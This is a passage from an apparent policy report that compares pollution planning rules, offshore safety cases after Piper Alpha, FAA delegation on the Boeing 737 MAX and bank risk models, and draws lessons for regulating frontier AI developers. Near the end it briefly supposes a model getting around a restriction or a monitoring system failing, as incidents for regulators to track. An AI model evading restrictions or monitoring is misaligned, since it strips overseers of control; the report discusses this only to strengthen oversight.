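| The Boeing 737 MAX | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing | Partly the FAA, partly Boeing employees acting for it |
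| Large banks before the 2008 crisis | Regulators, through international capital rules | The bank, with its own models | National regulators, who approved the models |

### Pollution plans in American factories

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to plan how to reduce pollution from toxic chemicals and publish reports on their progress. Each factory reviewed its own production, chose its own goals and decided how to meet them. The laws did not limit pollution or require particular equipment.

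Factories in other states had no such duty, so the two groups could be compared. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records from just over 31,000 plants and found that those with a duty to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production so that it created less pollution. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), the final report of the project that included Bennear's study, gives the difference as 30%.

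This case provides the best evidence of the four because it has a comparison group. The researchers also accounted for differences between states, such as other environmental rules and residents' attitudes. They could not rule out every difference, since states that pass such laws may also put pressure on factories in unrecorded ways.

Factories reported the figures themselves, and they had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount of it. Suppose a factory releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of one and cuts its use of the other to just below the reporting threshold. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, but its real releases may have fallen only to about 970.

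Stavins and Miller report that this effect could explain up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. This upper estimate assumes that factories kept releasing the unreported chemicals at the last reported rate. The effect doesn't overturn Bennear's result, because factories in every state faced a federal reporting threshold. But the 30% estimate would be too high if planning led more factories to fall below that threshold. California's AI law has a similar weakness, since a developer can avoid the law's duties by keeping every model under 10²⁶ operations.

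Requiring companies to publish figures, but not to plan, seems to have achieved less in at least one industry. The same project studied American chlorine plants from 1976 to 2001. Plants that had to disclose their toxic releases were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology, or to close if they used the older kind. Replacing the core of a chlorine plant is expensive, so disclosure might work better where improvements are cheap. Still, the contrast gives some support to legally requiring a risk management process as well as a published document.

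It is less clear how long the benefits of planning last. A factory probably finds the cheapest improvements when it writes its first plan, and may find very little by its fifth. A single figure of 30% could reflect either a lasting change in how managers work or one round of easy improvements.

Planning worked because a factory that wastes less solvent buys less solvent, so some of the improvements it discovers will pay for themselves. Stavins and Miller's project concluded that planning rules are most useful where planning itself tends to reduce risk, and where regulators can observe the planning more easily than the risk. Frontier AI fits the second condition well but the first less well, because many safeguards save the developer little. In the ransomware example, the company would have learned from a thorough plan that its safeguards cost it $8 million a year more than they saved it.

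Coglianese and Crum cite another success, a fall in foodborne illness after food companies had to plan for hazards. A food company also has a commercial reason to act on its plan, since customers who get sick may stop buying its products.

### British oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and 167 people died. Gas had leaked from a pump that workers restarted after maintenance. The operator, Occidental, had a permit system that should have prevented this kind of mistake. According to Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the same system had failed in an earlier accident, for which a court had fined the company.

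Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988, the second time just weeks before the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". An opposition politician told Parliament that the department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. The energy secretary answered that it now had 60 inspectors, but admitted that it struggled to recruit them even after raising their pay by 23%.

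Cullen doubted that more inspections of the same type would have helped, because inspectors had checked the equipment and largely overlooked how Occidental managed safety. The old rules were also mostly prescriptive, which encouraged companies to comply with each rule without assessing the dangers of their own platforms.

The government accepted Cullen's recommendations and moved responsibility from the Department of Energy to HSE. Each operator had to write a safety case for each installation, showing that it had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. It also had to audit itself, and HSE reviewed the audits. After November 1995, it was illegal to operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

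By March 1995, HSE had used this power to raise 13 problems that operators had to fix before it would accept their safety cases, and 575 more that might prevent acceptance. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that the results included new equipment and better fire protection on escape routes. Complying cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

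The evaluation also looked at 13 installations whose safety cases gave figures for the risk before and after the planned improvements. Expected deaths across all 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. But these figures came from the operators' own models, and 82% of the reduction came from three old platforms. Expected deaths at the other ten installations fell by a total of only about half a death a year.

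HSE was also judging its own regulations, though it hired outside researchers to survey the industry and acknowledged that other causes contributed. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and most of the others credited the Cullen report. Companies may also improve their safety soon after a fire on a competitor's platform, even without a new law.

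### What the accident data can show

Britain has had no comparable platform disaster since Piper Alpha in 1988, but this is weaker evidence that the new rules work than it seems. If such a disaster would have happened once every 25 years on average under the old rules, there would still have been a 22% chance of none in these 38 years.

Leaks of oil and gas are much more common, and any of them could start a fire. But nobody can use the official records to compare leaks before and after the disaster, because the records began only in October 1992, as a result of Cullen's inquiry (HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* explains the history).

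Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, found that leaks fell by about 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, after allowing for the age, type and location of installations. They credit both the companies and the regulator. However, their study has no comparison group, and the trend is no longer statistically significant once they include the oil price. High prices give companies more money for maintenance, and prices rose for much of the period, so the effect of prices is hard to separate from that of the companies' and regulator's efforts.

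The year-by-year results make it even less certain that the safety case explains the improvement. From 1996 to 2004, the leak rate stayed between 5% below and 8% above its 1995 level. It then fell, and was about 40% below that level from 2008 to 2010. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, which looks like a fault in the data. If the documents alone had made platforms safer, the improvement should have begun much sooner after the 1995 deadline.

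In 2004, HSE started a three-year programme of inspections that covered nearly 100 installations and concentrated on the equipment that prevents or limits a major accident. *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (Izundu, 2007) reports that more than half of the basic assets inspected were in poor condition. HSE threatened companies with closure or prosecution if they didn't improve.

All these installations needed an accepted safety case. Taf Powell, who ran HSE's offshore division, blamed cost-cutting during the low oil prices of the 1990s. Inspectors were particularly worried about the water-spray systems and the doors and ventilation of the refuges where crews shelter from a fire, which had all been important issues at Piper Alpha. Powell (2008), in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, adds that many companies claimed in their safety cases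 to be better than average because they kept improving, but few had a formal way of doing so.

Leaks fell during and after these inspections, which suggests but doesn't prove that the inspections helped. At the least, the platform visits revealed problems that HSE had not found, or had not corrected, by reading the operators' documents.

More recent figures are fairly good. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026 Quarter 1* (2026) lists 67 leaks in 2025, none of them major, compared with an average of 215 a year from 1992 to 2012. But the figures are unvalidated, the industry has shrunk, and the reporting rules have changed. The only major leak in the first quarter of 2026 was 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

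How leaks are classified also affects the count. According to minutes published by HSE (2025), there were probably no major leaks in 2024, but some significant gas leaks had been downgraded because of where they happened or how unlikely they were to escalate. In December 2025, HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) warned that inspectors were still finding serious failings in how companies isolate equipment from oil and gas, the kind of precaution that failed on Piper Alpha.

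### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers. For decades, the agency has let some employees of manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and it has too few engineers to do everything itself. Flying became far safer over that time, so delegation doesn't always fail, but it failed badly with the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

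In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and correct such a fault within seconds. During development, Boeing had also increased the furthest MCAS could move the stabiliser on the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

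The employees who acted for the FAA still worked for Boeing, so they had to tell their own employer when its plane wasn't ready. In a 2016 internal survey cited in the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure.

The regulator's judgement failed too. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had the power to ground the plane, but instead it told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure and let the plane keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

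In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees but tightened the rules. Among other changes, the FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf. That makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose people who will defer to it, though it still pays them.

An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake with MCAS by giving a model new tools after an assessor had approved it. Any delegated check therefore needs a rule for which changes the company must report and when it must test again.

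### Banks and their own risk models

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. From the late 1990s, international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover trading losses. A typical model estimated the loss that a bank would exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. Regulators required capital of at least three times that amount and compared the model's predictions with the bank's actual daily results.

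This system was much more precise than anything available for frontier AI. It also gave banks a reason to underestimate their risks, because a lower estimate let them do the same business with less of their shareholders' money.

Banks' risk models failed when American house prices fell. UBS, a Swiss bank, lost $18.7 billion in 2007 on investments linked to American home loans. In a report to shareholders the next year, it explained that its risk measures relied on five years of data from a period of fairly steady growth. It had also trusted the high ratings that credit agencies gave many of these investments. *The Turner Review*, a 2009 study by the head of Britain's financial regulator, criticised the whole industry for relying on short periods of recent data and for using models that did not account for the danger of many banks selling at once.

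UBS could have made these mistakes in good faith, but *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German banks by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, gives reason to suspect that banks also understate risk deliberately. Germany introduced model-based rules for loans in 2007, and banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, which made it possible to compare loans under the old and new rules. Where capital requirements depended on the bank's own estimate, loans defaulted more often than the bank had predicted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were risky. Banks with more to gain from low estimates understated the risk more.

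Regulators had approved these models, but a bank makes thousands of small choices when it builds one, and an outsider can hardly tell which of them were made to suit the bank. Later international rules kept the models but added limits that depend on them less. One requires a minimum amount of capital relative to everything the bank owns or has lent, regardless of its models' results. This limit treats safe and risky loans alike, so it can encourage a bank to make riskier ones, but it is much harder to manipulate.

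### How far the lessons carry over to frontier AI

Banks see thousands of loans default in an ordinary year, and their models still failed to predict the crisis. AI developers have no comparable record of accidents, so a government has even less reason to let a developer's own risk estimate determine how strong its safeguards must be. A fixed minimum, like the simple capital limit for banks, could require some protections for every frontier model regardless of the estimate. That minimum would need frequent revision and might burden a few harmless models.

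The offshore industry has a better way of collecting data, because its operators report minor incidents as well as disasters. In March 2026, for example, one operator reported a gas leak of less than one kilogram. California's AI law, by contrast, generally requires a developer to report a theft of model weights only if somebody is killed or injured. Regulators could learn much more from routine reports of smaller failures, such as when a model gets around a restriction or a monitoring system stops working.

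They would have to interpret those reports carefully. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution planning, points out that closer monitoring can make reported pollution rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The same is probably true of reported AI incidents.

Frontier AI systems change faster than oil platforms. A platform works for decades, and after Piper Alpha, Britain took more than seven years to accept a safety case for every installation. Operators then had to resubmit each case every three years. A frontier developer might release a dozen models in that time. An AI safety case would need updating whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards changed significantly, which is practical only if reviewers can reuse most of the previous case.

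The speed of AI development also makes it dangerous to wait for a disaster before changing the rules. A government committee recommended a goal-setting approach to offshore safety in 1980, eight years before the Piper Alpha disaster, but ministers did little about it. Stricter rules for aircraft certification and bank capital also came only after disasters. If the first AI disaster could be much larger than these, waiting to learn from it would risk too much harm.

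Nobody will be able to repeat Bennear's study with frontier developers, because there are about a dozen of them instead of 31,000. If two developers with a legal duty to manage safety risks have fewer incidents than two without one, the difference could easily be luck. Researchers could learn more by comparing individual safeguards across many models, or by comparing the same company's incidents before and after a new duty.

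A small industry is easier to inspect. HSE needed three years to visit nearly 100 installations, whereas a public body could keep a few examiners at every frontier developer all year. But close contact with a few powerful companies is also risky. The FAA depended on Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners, for much of its knowledge. AI examiners could become just as dependent on developers, and their agency would have to be willing to stop a release that an important company badly wanted.

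Occidental and Boeing both had strong reasons to prevent an accident, but their managers still overlooked warnings or trusted poor analysis. Occidental lost its platform, and Boeing could not deliver its best-selling plane for well over a year. An AI developer may lose very little if its model helps criminals attack other firms, so its self-interest is likely to protect the public even less.
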